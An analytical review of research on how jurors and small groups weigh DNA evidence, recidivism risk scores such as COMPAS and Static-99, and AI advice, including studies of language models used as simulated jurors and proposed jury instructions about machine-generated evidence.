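The Delaware researchers also tested whether four aids would help jurors understand the evidence. The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) describes six groups of ten juries. One group had no aids, one could only take notes, three could take notes and had one other aid each (a checklist, a notebook or the chance to ask questions), and one had all four aids.

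The notebook contained the experts' slides, a glossary, a witness list and a copy of the checklist. The checklist divided the dispute into seven steps. Jurors first considered whether the robber had probably worn the sweatshirt, then whether the FBI had identified the DNA correctly and whose calculation to accept. Near the end, they set the number of possible sources at six, 57 or a figure of their own, and finally judged how likely it was that the hairs came from the defendant.

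Jurors liked the aids more than the test results justified. After deliberation, jurors with aids did not understand the DNA evidence significantly better than jurors without any. But jurors with notebooks did better than the rest of the jurors, and those with checklists did better than those without on the longer test that included the probability questions. Jurors with notebooks and jurors with all four aids also did better than those who could only take notes.

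It is odd that an aid would beat notes alone but not beat having no aids. The notes-only juries may have done poorly by chance, which could easily happen with ten juries per group. The results also cannot separate the effect of the notebook from that of the checklist inside it. Jurors who used these two aids scored higher than those who had them and ignored them. However, jurors who read a glossary may also pay closer attention to the trial.

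Taking notes and asking questions did not improve understanding. Hans points out that both have often helped in other studies, and that this trial lasted only about an hour. Memory would matter more in a trial lasting several days. Only 22% of the jurors who could ask questions did so, and the rest most often explained that they felt no need to. Those who did ask had taken more mathematics and science courses, so the jurors most likely to need an explanation were probably not the ones asking for it. Ten of the 49 questions for the experts were about the FBI's database. An answer to such a question could give the whole jury a shared fact to settle a disagreement with.

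The checklist had the same potential, but juries hardly used it together. Of the jurors who received one, 86% said they had reviewed it, but jurors referred to its questions aloud in only seven of the 20 juries with checklists. Two juries tried to work through the steps as a group, but both gave up about halfway when the conversation turned to related evidence. Any benefit from the checklist probably came from jurors reading it on their own.

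## Groups and individuals using the same recidivism algorithm

The mock-jury experiments mostly compared people's opinions before and after a discussion. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to predict reoffending alone or in a group, and gave everyone predictions from the same algorithm. Groups followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, including when it was wrong. This is the most direct evidence on whether discussion makes people defer less to a risk score, although the participants were not trying a case.

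### Six defendants and a prediction for each

The researchers recruited 326 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each profile listed eight facts, including the defendant's age, race, criminal record and current charge.

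Each profile included a prediction from COMPAS. The researchers converted its score of 1 to 10 into a statement that the defendant would reoffend, if the score was 5 or higher, or would not. Participants never saw the score, so they saw the same prediction for a defendant who scored 5, the bottom of the medium band, as for one who scored 10.

Each participant first practised alone on eight defendants and learned after each one whether the person had reoffended. COMPAS was right about five of the eight (62.5%), and participants averaged 63.1%. They therefore had good reason to think that the algorithm was no better at the task than they were.

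Then 93 people judged six more defendants alone, while 233 did so in groups. Group members discussed each defendant in a text chatroom, and all had to choose the same prediction before moving on. The researchers tried to form groups of three, but some members dropped out or stopped responding, which left 49 groups of three and 43 pairs. Participants earned 40 cents for each correct prediction.

### More agreement, whether the algorithm was right or wrong

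| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Predicted correctly | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The first three differences are statistically significant. Chiang and his co-authors treated each group as a single data point in these comparisons. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

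Accuracy barely changed because groups did better than individuals when COMPAS was right and worse when it was wrong, and these differences nearly cancelled out. The two situations were almost equally common, as COMPAS was right about 17 (57%) of the 30 defendants in the pool from which the researchers drew the cases. Someone who had copied every prediction without reading the profiles would have done about as well as the groups.

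Groups were also no better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. Individuals followed the algorithm 10 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and groups 8 points more often. Discussion seems to have raised agreement with the algorithm whether it was right or wrong.

Anyone would have struggled to do much better, though. A reasonable prediction about a person's future can still turn out wrong, and a profile of eight facts may not be enough to identify which predictions will. A group that followed COMPAS on a defendant who did not reoffend had not necessarily overlooked anything. The 68% figure is therefore weak evidence about how juries would treat a DNA analysis with a flaw that a witness had exposed.

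### Confidence, race and credit

Individuals were much less confident in their predictions when they had gone against the algorithm, but groups showed no similar drop. When they rejected a wrong prediction by the algorithm, group members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.81 for individuals (p = 0.047 after adjustment for multiple tests).

Chiang and his co-authors suggest that groups reject the algorithm's prediction when a member finds the case obvious and says so. That would make a group's rejections better founded than an individual's. But groups rejected the algorithm's predictions less often than individuals did, so they may have done so only in easier cases. Members who have just agreed on an answer may also reassure one another, whether or not it is right.

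Groups had a smaller racial gap in accuracy than individuals. Individuals predicted correctly for 48.4% of Black defendants, 14 points below their rate for White defendants. Groups predicted correctly for 56.9% of Black defendants and 58.7% of White defendants. This is surprising because groups relied more on COMPAS, which wrongly predicted reoffending for 44% of the Black defendants in the pool who did not reoffend, but for only 11% of the White defendants who did not.

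Other measures give less reason to call the groups fairer. Both individuals and groups predicted reoffending 8 or 9 percentage points more often for Black defendants, although the researchers had chosen cases in which the true rates were equal. When two profiles differed only in race, groups treated them no more equally than individuals did. Of the three main fairness measures, only the gap in accuracy differed reliably between groups and individuals (p = 0.028), and correcting for three tests would raise the p-value to about 0.08.

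At the end, participants learned what had happened to each defendant and divided the credit or blame on a pie chart. Chiang and his co-authors rescaled the answers so that 1 meant an equal share. For correct predictions, individuals gave themselves 1.10 and the algorithm 0.89, while group members gave themselves 1.01 and the algorithm 0.96. The difference came mainly from cases when the algorithm had also been right. When the final prediction was wrong, group members did not blame the algorithm more than individuals did, so they do not seem to have used it as a scapegoat. The analysis apparently treated each person's several ratings as separate, which makes these small differences look more certain than they are.

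### Opening the discussion and breaking ties

In the chat records, many groups began their discussion with the algorithm's prediction. One member opened with "I agree with the machine prediction", and another summed up a case as "one prior, could go either way. machine says will." Another member of that second group objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that he had committed the first as a juvenile, and the group predicted that he would not reoffend.

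Group members also used the algorithm to support conclusions they had reached from the profile. One argued that a woman would not reoffend because she had been "squeaky clean for 42 years", then added that the machine agreed. Others questioned its reliability, and one pointed out that it had been wrong on many of the practice cases. Some groups never mentioned the algorithm.

Other groups followed the algorithm when members could not agree. One group was divided over a 33-year-old charged with stealing a car. A member who had been wavering wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". The person who had first suspected that the man would reoffend replied that they would go along with the others.

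Chiang and his co-authors do not say how often this happened, but a social decision scheme shows how much it could matter. Suppose that each member's first opinion matches the algorithm 60% of the time, as the individuals' final answers did. The majority in a group of three will then match it in 65% of cases. Pairs that settle every disagreement by following the algorithm will match it in 84% of cases, because they reject it only when both members start out against it. With 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, the average is 74%, close to the observed 73%. If pairs settled disagreements with a coin toss instead, the average would be 63%.

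The same calculation predicts that groups would follow the algorithm 77% of the time when it was right and 65% when it was wrong, close to the actual figures of 76% and 68%. Tie-breaking in pairs could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between groups and individuals, even if nobody in the chatroom came to trust the algorithm more. The calculation assumes that members form their first opinions independently and that all cases are equally hard, and the close fit does not prove that groups behaved this way. Comparing pairs with groups of three would be a good test, because tie-breaking should produce a gap of almost 20 points between them.

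If the effect comes from tie-breaking, it should be weaker in a jury. At the same 60% rate, a pair splits evenly in 48% of cases and a jury of 12 in 18%. A jury can also report that it is deadlocked, whereas these groups had to agree before they could continue.

People may turn to an algorithm in a disagreement because it seems neutral. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) found across five studies of consumers that people deciding jointly were less averse to algorithmic recommendations than people deciding alone. A stronger preference for neutrality statistically explained the difference, and people were more likely to choose the algorithm when the partners had different goals. Jurors who disagree about a defendant may find it easier to accept a score than to concede to each other. But in court one side has usually introduced the score,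 so it may not seem neutral.

### Groups whose members thought differently

Chiang and his co-authors also looked at whether diverse groups relied less on the algorithm. In a sign-up session a few days earlier, participants had judged another eight defendants without the algorithm. The researchers used these judgments to see how a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge affected each person's predictions. They classed a group as diverse if even its two most similar members tended to lean in opposite directions.

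The 13 diverse groups followed the algorithm in 60% of cases, the same rate as individuals, while the other 79 groups followed it in 75%. This did not make the diverse groups more accurate. They were also less even-handed when two profiles differed only in race, and tended to predict a lower risk for the Black defendant.

The result fits poorly with the tie-breaking explanation, since groups with more disagreement should need a tiebreaker more often. Perhaps members with opposing views had more to say about the profile and so thought less about the prediction. However, the researchers warn against reading much into a comparison with only 13 groups on one side. Their definition also makes it easier for a pair to count as diverse than a group of three, which qualifies only if all three possible pairings are dissimilar. The comparison may therefore partly reflect group size.

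### Did groups defer more, or only agree more?

People who follow a prediction may not be relying on it, because they can reach the same conclusion by themselves. The researchers had no groups that worked without the algorithm, so they could not measure how much it changed the groups' decisions.

In a pilot study, people who judged the same 30 defendants without help agreed with COMPAS 42.3% of the time, so seeing its predictions seems to have raised individuals' agreement by about 18 points. If the algorithm had the same effect on groups, they would have had to agree with it about 55% of the time without seeing it. Majority voting would not explain this, because it would lower agreement slightly, from 42.3% to about 40%. Discussion might have changed how groups interpreted the profiles, but it would have had to bring their judgments much closer to COMPAS's by coincidence. Groups probably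 deferred to the algorithm more than individuals did, though the experiment did not test this directly.

The group chat may have caused some of that deference. Its first message always came from a "risk analysis bot" that repeated the algorithm's prediction, which members could already see beside the profile. Individuals had no chat and saw the prediction only once. Repeating the prediction may have made it more memorable, and presenting it as a message may have made the algorithm seem like another member of the group. Because the bot's message always came first, it is also less surprising that so many discussions began with the algorithm. The comparison would have been fairer if individuals had seen the same message or if it had been left out of the chat.

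Assignment to the two conditions was also not fully random. Participants assigned to a group waited in an online lobby, and the researchers moved anyone who had waited more than five minutes to the individual condition. Of the 93 individuals, 22 had been moved. These 22 may have differed from the rest, for instance because they took part at a quieter time of day, but they are unlikely to explain the result. If the other 71 had followed the algorithm as often as groups did, the 22 would have had to follow it in only 18% of cases to bring the individual average down to 60%. The two conditions also did not differ significantly in accuracy or reliance during the practice cases.

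The finding that groups agreed more with COMPAS is fairly secure. Its cause is less clear, because the group condition combined discussion with an extra reminder and a requirement to agree.

### From a chatroom to a jury room

The participants were anonymous strangers typing short messages about six defendants in quick succession. No witness explained how COMPAS worked and no lawyer challenged it, so the groups had less to discuss than a jury that had heard a good cross-examination would. At the end, neither individuals nor group members had much idea which facts influenced COMPAS's predictions. The correlation between the importance they gave each fact and its actual importance was 0.05 for individuals and 0.10 for group members, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

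The task also had no burden of proof, so a participant who doubted COMPAS could not argue that the doubt required an acquittal. This makes the experiment a poor model of a trial over guilt. It is closer to a capital sentencing hearing or a sexually violent predator proceeding, though even there jurors apply a legal standard rather than just predicting an outcome.

Practice with feedback could have made participants either more or less likely to defer to COMPAS. They saw that it made many mistakes, which should have discouraged deference, but they also saw that they did no better themselves. Jurors never find out how often their own predictions of violence come true, so they may be more confident in their judgment than these participants were.

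### When groups resisted the machine

A newer experiment with a simulated chatbot found the opposite. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students working alone and to six groups of four. The chatbot answered 13 of the puzzles correctly. Groups were less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one from the chatbot. They finished with 75% to 79% of the puzzles correct, compared with 69% for individuals.

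Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for a correct minority to prevail include being able to show the others why the answer is right. A student who has solved a logic puzzle can do this, but nobody can show that a defendant will reoffend. The students had also answered every puzzle privately before they saw the chatbot's advice, whereas participants using COMPAS saw its prediction from the start. Some of the student groups had agreed on an answer before they saw the advice, and a shared answer may be harder to change than one person's because several people already support it.

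The experiment is only suggestive because it had so few groups. The exact number is unclear because the paper reports six, but the average numbers of women and men per group that it gives are possible only with seven.

Some of its groups discussed each puzzle before seeing the chatbot's answer, and others saw the answer first. Those that talked first were misled less often, but they also stuck to more of their own mistakes. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a similar trade-off in two laboratory experiments on team predictions. When advice came early, teams adopted it more readily and put less effort into working out together how the evidence related to the outcome. This improved their decisions overall but harmed them when the algorithm was poor.

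These findings suggest that groups might have followed COMPAS less if they had discussed each defendant before seeing its prediction. Jurors hear a risk score during the trial, before they deliberate, so they are more like people who receive advice early. They also hear plenty of other evidence, which may give them a firmer opinion than eight facts can.

Adding a second person does not by itself prevent over-reliance on automation. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared 48 students flying a simulated aircraft alone with 48 two-person crews. An automated aid gave six instructions that contradicted the gauges or the map, which participants knew were always accurate. Participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six, and having a partner made no reliable difference. But the partner was busy with arithmetic problems and the pilot pressed all the buttons, so the crews had little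 opportunity to deliberate.

### Groups and language models

Experiments with language models show that groups do not always defer heavily to AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams that began with the right answer let an AI system mislead them only 1.7% of the time. Teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from its help. Quiz players often know that they know an answer, which must make bad advice easier to reject. The experiment had no individuals for comparison, so it cannot show whether working in a team protected the players.

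The teams did worse when agreement from the AI systems gave them a reason to feel sure. When two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, they misled teams more than 10% of the time. When one AI system gave the same wrong answer as a team, the team failed to use the available correct advice 64.5% of the time. A jury could have the same difficulty if a risk score matched most members' first impression. Members of the COMPAS groups similarly cited the algorithm's agreement as support.

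In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), individuals received advice from a panel of AIs on several tasks, including predicting reoffending. They followed the panel most when it was unanimous. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform but did not necessarily make their decisions more accurate. Chiang's team tested a related approach with groups in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, adding an AI dissenter to the discussion.

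It is also unclear whether groups rely more on AI in harder cases. Chiang and his co-authors thought the difficulty of predicting reoffending might have encouraged their groups to follow COMPAS. In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) had 256 people plan trips in pairs with advice from an imperfect AI system, and varied how many constraints the pairs had to consider and how certain the information was. Pairs disagreed with the AI more when the task was more complex or uncertain. However, people have much more to check the advice against when planning a route than when reading a defendant's profile.

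Language models can also take part in the discussion, as the risk analysis bot did in a very limited way. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, decided how to divide real money among charities. Language models facilitated many of the discussions. They did not significantly improve agreement, but they shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred discussions with a facilitator, mainly because they found them more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. They also reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted the allocations.

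## Evidence from real jurors and trials

The participants in these experiments made decisions that affected no one's freedom. To learn how real jurors treat risk scores, researchers usually have to question them after the trial. Much of this evidence comes from sexually violent predator trials in Texas, where jurors hear actuarial scores and decide whether a man is likely to reoffend.

### Risk scores in Texas courtrooms

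Marcus Boccaccini, Daniel Murrie and colleagues surveyed 299 jurors at the end of 26 of these trials. Franklin (2013), in *Texas SVP jurors ignoring actuarial risk scores*, reports that every jury heard results from three instruments: the Static-99 (the predecessor of the Static-99R), the Minnesota Sex Offender Screening Tool-Revised and the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. The researchers could not compare scores with verdicts, because 25 juries voted for confinement and the other deadlocked. Instead, they asked jurors how likely the man was to commit a new sex offence within a year of release and how difficult the decision had been, and neither answer varied with the scores.

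This result fits the experiments in which mock jurors gave actuarial testimony less weight than clinical testimony, but it is weak evidence that the scores had no effect. Everyone on a jury heard the same scores, so the survey effectively compared 26 trials. With 26 trials, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between the score and a jury's average rating only if the correlation is about 0.5 or stronger. Scores also help officials and prosecutors decide which men to bring to trial. A man with a low score may be on trial because something else about him alarmed them, and it may alarm the jury too.

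The survey also cannot show whether deliberation changed the scores' influence, because jurors answered only once, after the verdict. The scores may have influenced jurors at first and lost that influence in discussion, as in Krauss and Lee's experiment, or jurors may never have given them any weight.

Jurors gave lower risk ratings when the defence had called an expert, which happened in only seven of the 26 trials. Jurors in those seven trials were also more sceptical that experts can predict reoffending. But defence lawyers often struggle to find an expert who will testify for an obviously dangerous client, so the men in those trials may have posed less of a risk.

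### When a 1% chance counts as likely

Jurors can believe a risk score and still find it irrelevant. Knighton, Murrie and colleagues (2014), in *How Likely Is “Likely To Reoffend” in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, surveyed 153 of the 168 jurors from 14 Texas trials, all of which ended in confinement. Texas law allows civil commitment only if the offender is "likely" to commit another violent sexual offence, but neither the legislature nor the courts had set a probability for "likely". The researchers asked jurors whether they would call a new sex crime likely if the chance were 1%, 15%, 25%, 50% or 75%.

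More than half of the jurors (53.6%) said that a 1% chance of reoffending was enough to consider a man likely to reoffend. The share rose to 81.7% for a 15% chance and 97.4% for a 25% chance. The Static-99 tables gave reoffending rates from 5% to 52%, depending on the man's score and the follow-up period. All of these rates exceed 1%, so a juror with that threshold would not consider any man safe enough to release based on his score. The same juror would consider the average sex offender leaving a Texas prison likely to reoffend, since 3.2% faced a new sexual charge within about five years.

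The scores may have influenced how jurors defined "likely". Among jurors who had heard a low or moderately low Static-99 score, 74% counted a 1% chance of reoffending as likely, compared with 52% of those who had heard a moderately high score and 31% of those who had heard a high one. All of these jurors had just served on a jury that confined someone. Those who had heard a low score could reconcile that verdict with the law only by counting a small risk as likely. Knighton and colleagues suggest that one explanation for such low thresholds is motivated reasoning, in which people reach a conclusion first and then find a justification for it. If so, the scores affected how jurors explained their verdicts more than the verdicts themselves.

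The pattern is less certain than the p-value of 0.004 makes it look, because the analysis treated members of the same jury as independent. If their answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the p-value would rise to about 0.27. The questions also always started at 1% and went up, which may have encouraged jurors to accept low figures.

### What jurors said had influenced them

In *Jurors report that risk measure scores matter in sexually violent predator trials* (2015), Turner, Boccaccini and colleagues asked 462 jurors from 40 trials what had influenced their decisions. Jurors gave the most weight to the man's sexual offending history, his failure to change and his lack of remorse. They gave less weight to risk scores and psychopathy, but those who reported being influenced by the instruments were especially likely to consider the man a high risk.

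Offending history is reasonable to consider, and the Static-99 already counts it, so a juror who mentions a man's earlier crimes but not his score may be using some of the same information. Remorse is a weak predictor of future offending, but it is easy to talk about. It was also one of the traits that distinguished the clinicians' testimony in Cox's experiment, where discussion widened the gap in psychopathy ratings.

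Krauss and Sales's experiment showed that people are not always right about what influenced them. Real jurors have also just justified their decision to one another, so they may remember the reasons that were easiest to defend.

In court, jurors' response to a score is also hard to separate from their response to the expert who presents it. *'He seems odd'* (2021) tested a score without an expert. The 427 online participants read about either a bank manager who volunteered at a homeless shelter or a janitor whose neighbour called him odd. These details do not predict sexual reoffending, but participants considered the janitor the greater risk. After both groups read the same written Static-99R result, which indicated moderate risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

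So a score may help people set aside an irrelevant impression when no witness or lawyer is competing for their attention. But these participants read a short description and decided alone, whereas in a jury room somebody could bring up the neighbour's remark again.

### Capital jurors in South Carolina

In his dissent in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, Justice Harry Blackmun warned that psychiatrists' predictions of violence reached jurors with an "aura of scientific infallibility". *Expert Testimony in Capital Sentencing* (2005) looked for that influence in the Capital Jury Project's interviews with 214 jurors from 65 South Carolina murder trials, 30 of which had ended in a death sentence.

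Of the 176 jurors who answered a question about prosecution experts, 84 remembered a psychiatrist or psychologist testifying for the state at the sentencing stage. These 84 were not significantly more likely than the others to think the defendant would be violent in future. This held in all eight statistical models, most of which controlled for factors such as the defendant's criminal record and the seriousness of the crime. Those two factors did predict jurors' fears of violence.

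Interviewers asked a smaller group directly about expert testimony on future danger. Of the 25 who had heard any, 21 said it was unimportant or only somewhat important to their assessment.

The study provides little evidence about formulas in particular, because it did not record whether the experts had used one, or even what most of them had testified about. Some may have appeared only to dispute the defence's claim that the defendant was mentally ill. Prosecutors may also call an expert mainly when the criminal record does not already make the defendant look dangerous. In that case, the testimony could raise jurors' fears to the level found in other trials without producing a correlation between testimony and fear. The sample was large enough to detect an association between defence experts and jurors' belief that the defendant was mentally disturbed, but it could have been too small to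 detect a weaker effect of the state's experts.

Even if these experts had little influence, jurors still talked a lot about whether the defendant would be dangerous. *Expert Testimony in Capital Sentencing* cites earlier research from the same project in which South Carolina jurors discussed future violence at length even when the prosecution had not raised it, often giving less attention to evidence in the defendant's favour. Jurors who ignore an expert's prediction may therefore replace it with their own.

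### What public defenders think jurors believe

Evidence about forensic software comes from lawyers who have argued against it. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 13 American public defenders and four people who support their work: a scientist, two technologists and a technology law expert. Several interviewees complained that judges admitted results from probabilistic genotyping software because they assumed it was as reliable as ordinary DNA analysis. Scientists widely accept ordinary analysis of a good sample from one person, but still disagree about how well the software handles complex mixtures.

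Interviewees described a similar problem with jurors, who they thought stopped asking questions once they heard the word "DNA". One defender blamed television crime dramas and imagined a juror saying, "CSI taught me that DNA is the answer to all problems." Another interviewee said that a likelihood ratio of 800 octillion sounds like certainty to people who don't know what it means. Jurors were also unlikely to notice the difference between the two kinds of analysis unless a witness explained it, since even some defence lawyers had read laboratory reports without realising that the results came from software.

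This account of what jurors think comes only from the defense. Public defenders represent people whom the software has incriminated, and they learn the verdict without hearing the deliberation. A conviction after a DNA result does not show that the jury trusted the result too much, since the result may have been correct or the other evidence may have been strong. Jin and Salehi did not interview jurors, prosecutors or judges, and they caution that their interviewees may not be typical of defenders elsewhere.

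The experiments are consistent with part of the account. Mock jurors trusted familiar fingerprint evidence far more than a new voice-comparison technique, so jurors might well extend their trust in DNA to anything called DNA evidence. The experiments give less support to some defenders' belief that jurors trust machines because machines seem objective, since sophisticated equipment made no difference in the study by Koehler and his co-authors.

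The interviews also suggest that many challenges to forensic software never reach a jury. Defenders said that when they came close to a serious challenge, the prosecution or the software company might withdraw the evidence, or the prosecution might offer an attractive plea deal. If this happens often, jurors who seem uncritical of software may have heard little criticism of it.

### How well mock juries represent real ones

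Mock trials often match the two sides more evenly than real trials do. The state called both a psychologist and a psychiatrist in each of the 14 trials that Knighton and colleagues studied, while the defence called an expert in only four. The students in Cox's experiment always heard one expert on each side. This design can show how a jury handles disagreement between experts, but it may exaggerate how much doubt a typical jury hears.

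Responsibility for someone's freedom might make real jurors examine a score more carefully, or it might make them afraid to release a man who could attack someone, whatever his score. The very low thresholds in Texas look more like the second response, although those jurors were also judging men the state had selected as dangerous.

Mock juries often have only half an hour to deliberate. *Diverging Decisions?*, for example, counted any jury that was not unanimous by then as hung. A real jury can normally deliberate for much longer, which gives a lone doubter more time to explain a flaw in the software but also gives the majority more time to wear that person down. Real trials can also last for days, so jurors may forget the details of an expert's testimony before they discuss it.

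Smaller juries are also less likely to notice a flaw. If each juror has an independent 10% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one does is 72% in a jury of 12, 47% in a jury of six and 27% in a group of three. The small groups that used COMPAS therefore had fewer chances to find a reason to reject a prediction. Full-sized mock juries are possible but require many participants. *Juror characteristics on trial* had 108, which made up only nine juries.

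An artificial trial can still support a fair comparison between juries and individuals if its unrealistic features affect both equally. A shortened transcript may affect both roughly equally, but a deadline for agreement affects only juries. Time limits and group size are therefore a bigger concern when studying the effects of deliberation than the use of students or written testimony, although researchers have studied the latter more.

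### Language models as substitute jurors

Simulation is tempting because real participants are expensive. A language model could generate answers for all 3,120 jurors in Kerr and colleagues' calculation at little cost. The answers would be useful only if they resembled those of human jurors, and tests published in 2025 and 2026 produced conflicting results on how closely they do.

Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, collected 2,304 responses from three models to a sexual assault case that researchers had already tested on people. According to *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?*, those people were 752 university students. Like the students, the models judged White defendants more harshly than Black ones and were more likely to convict when there were five accusers instead of one. Unlike the students, they judged guilt more likely when the accuser had reported the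 assault sooner.

The models matched the students less well on verdicts. Their average estimate of the probability of guilt was slightly higher than the students' (about 64% compared with 59%), but they returned guilty verdicts only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the students. This error would carry over to simulated juries. The voting patterns that Devine and colleagues compiled for six-person juries imply that about 24% of juries will convict if 49% of individuals favour conviction, but fewer than 4% will if 21% do.

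The models' answers also varied too little. The standard deviation of the students' guilt ratings ranged from 22 to 32 points across the versions of the case, while the models' ranged from 3 to 12. Sun and colleagues see this consistency as a possible benefit because it could make legal decisions more predictable. But it is a serious defect for research on deliberation, because jurors who start with nearly the same opinion have little to argue about.

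Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, tried to create variety by giving each model the sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education of a real participant. About 1,200 people had rated, from 0 to 10, how much a codefendant's confession increased the likelihood of guilt. These were the models' errors:

| | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
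| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

People's ratings differed from the group average by 2.03 points, so predicting that average for everyone would have been more accurate than any of the models. GPT-4.1 got the overall average almost exactly right but was poor at predicting who would differ from it. Harrington and Stillwell had earlier let models invent their own jurors, who included Michael Scott, the manager from the television comedy *The Office*, and a 102-year-old who worked as both a marine biologist and a DJ.

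Training an open model on the human ratings made it considerably more accurate. That could help with similar cases, but ratings of confessions don't measure how people respond to a bullet-comparison score. A researcher would need new human data to test whether the model could predict those responses.

Other tests also disagree. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that simulated jurors reproduced several findings from legal psychology, such as the persistence of early impressions. But Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case* quotes a 2025 analysis by Schweitzer and Jessica Salerno, who found that commercial AI jurors differed widely from people, from one another and even from their own earlier answers. The post favours experienced jury consultants over AI jurors, but the findings it quotes are the researchers' own. The choice of test explains part of the disagreement,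 because a model can respond to a change in the evidence in the same direction as people do and still be far off on how many would convict.

Better language models will not necessarily be better substitutes for human jurors. NYU Shanghai's *AI Models Show Promise in Evaluating Complex Forensic Evidence in Legal Contexts* describes a repeat of a 2020 experiment on firearms testimony, using language models instead of people. The models' answers showed more doubt after a good cross-examination, and unlike the human participants, the models never convicted on inconclusive evidence. Models with added forensic knowledge were more cautious still. These are good qualities in an adviser, but a simulated juror that does not make human mistakes cannot show whether deliberation would correct those mistakes.

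All of these tests examined jurors separately. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) had models deliberate in the roles from *12 Angry Men*, the film in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. The simulated juries usually ended without a verdict. The dissenter argued recognisably in character but did not change the others' votes. Only Llama 4 Scout reached a verdict and produced a run of changed votes, although it was not the most capable model tested.

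The film is a poor standard because real juries rarely reverse an eleven-to-one majority. They do not usually deadlock either, and the holdout is more likely to give way than to persuade the others. Simulated jurors who neither persuade one another nor yield to the majority cannot show how discussion would change a jury's deference to a machine.

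## Instructions, opposing experts and other safeguards

People tend to put too much trust in an eyewitness who picks a suspect out of a set of photographs, and judges already warn jurors about this kind of evidence. In 2012, the New Jersey courts released an unusually detailed warning. An experiment on it shows that a safeguard can make jurors more suspicious without making them better at telling good evidence from bad.

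### A warning that lowered every conviction rate

The New Jersey instruction tells jurors that memory does not work like a video recording and that a confident witness may still be wrong. It adds that an officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect may reveal it, and that a lineup should include at least six people. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested the instruction on 335 online participants, who each watched a 30-to-40-minute video of a murder trial. The case depended on a witness who had identified the defendant from photographs.

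In the strong version of the trial, the officer did not know who the suspect was, warned the witness that the culprit might not be in the lineup, and showed eight photographs. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, gave no warning and showed five. The two versions differed in ten such ways. The judge then read either the New Jersey instruction or a short one modelled on Florida's, which lists general questions such as whether the witness seemed to have an accurate memory. Participants voted alone, without deliberating.

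Under the standard instruction, 23% of mock jurors convicted on the weak identification and 26% on the strong one, compared with 9% and 12% under the New Jersey instruction. After adjustment for age, sex, race and education, the odds of a conviction were 2.55 times higher with the standard instruction. But the difference in conviction rates between the weak and strong identifications was three percentage points under both instructions.

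An ideal instruction would have left the 26% unchanged and cut the 23% to about 9%, creating a gap of 17 points. With about 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but probably not one that large. The 95% confidence interval for the gap under the New Jersey instruction is about −6 to 13 points.

Participants showed no sign of noticing a problem. On a six-point scale, every group rated its understanding of the judge's instructions above 5.5. Those who heard the New Jersey instruction also rated the weak identification about as influential as the strong one (4.15 and 4.12).

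Papailiou and colleagues review two earlier experiments that make useful comparisons. Greene tested the *Telfaire* instruction, a warning from the 1970s that reminds jurors to consider, for example, how good a view the witness had. Pawlenko and colleagues gave students a 24-slide lesson on what makes an identification reliable. These are the shares who convicted:

| | Weak identification | Strong identification |
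|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 23% | 26% |
| New Jersey instruction | 9% | 12% |
| No *Telfaire* instruction | 3% | 41% |
| *Telfaire* instruction | 3% | 7% |
| Standard instructions, no slides | about 30% | about 30% |
| Slides | 16% | 55% |

The *Telfaire* instruction was harmful because people in Greene's experiment could tell the two identifications apart without it, and mostly stopped doing so with it. Only the slides improved sensitivity, raising convictions when the evidence was strong and lowering them when it was weak. A general warning could not be expected to do both. However, the 293 students read a short written case, so the slides may not account for all of the difference from New Jersey. It is also unclear who would present such a lesson in court.

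The New Jersey result might not hold for juries that deliberate. A juror who remembers that the officer showed five photographs, and that the judge said six, can show the others the discrepancy in one sentence. In the experiment by Salerno and her co-authors, participants responded differently to sound and flawed evidence only after discussion. But discussion would also strengthen the general suspicion. The voting patterns that Devine and colleagues compiled imply that about 5% of six-person juries will convict if about 25% of individuals favour conviction, and about 1% will if 10% do.

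### What a judge might say about AI

The committee that drafts evidence rules for US federal courts has suggested a similar warning about AI. Its *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives draft guidance for cases in which jurors receive an AI system's output without an expert to explain it. Under this guidance, a judge should consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong, and that they should not assume it is reliable simply because a machine produced it.

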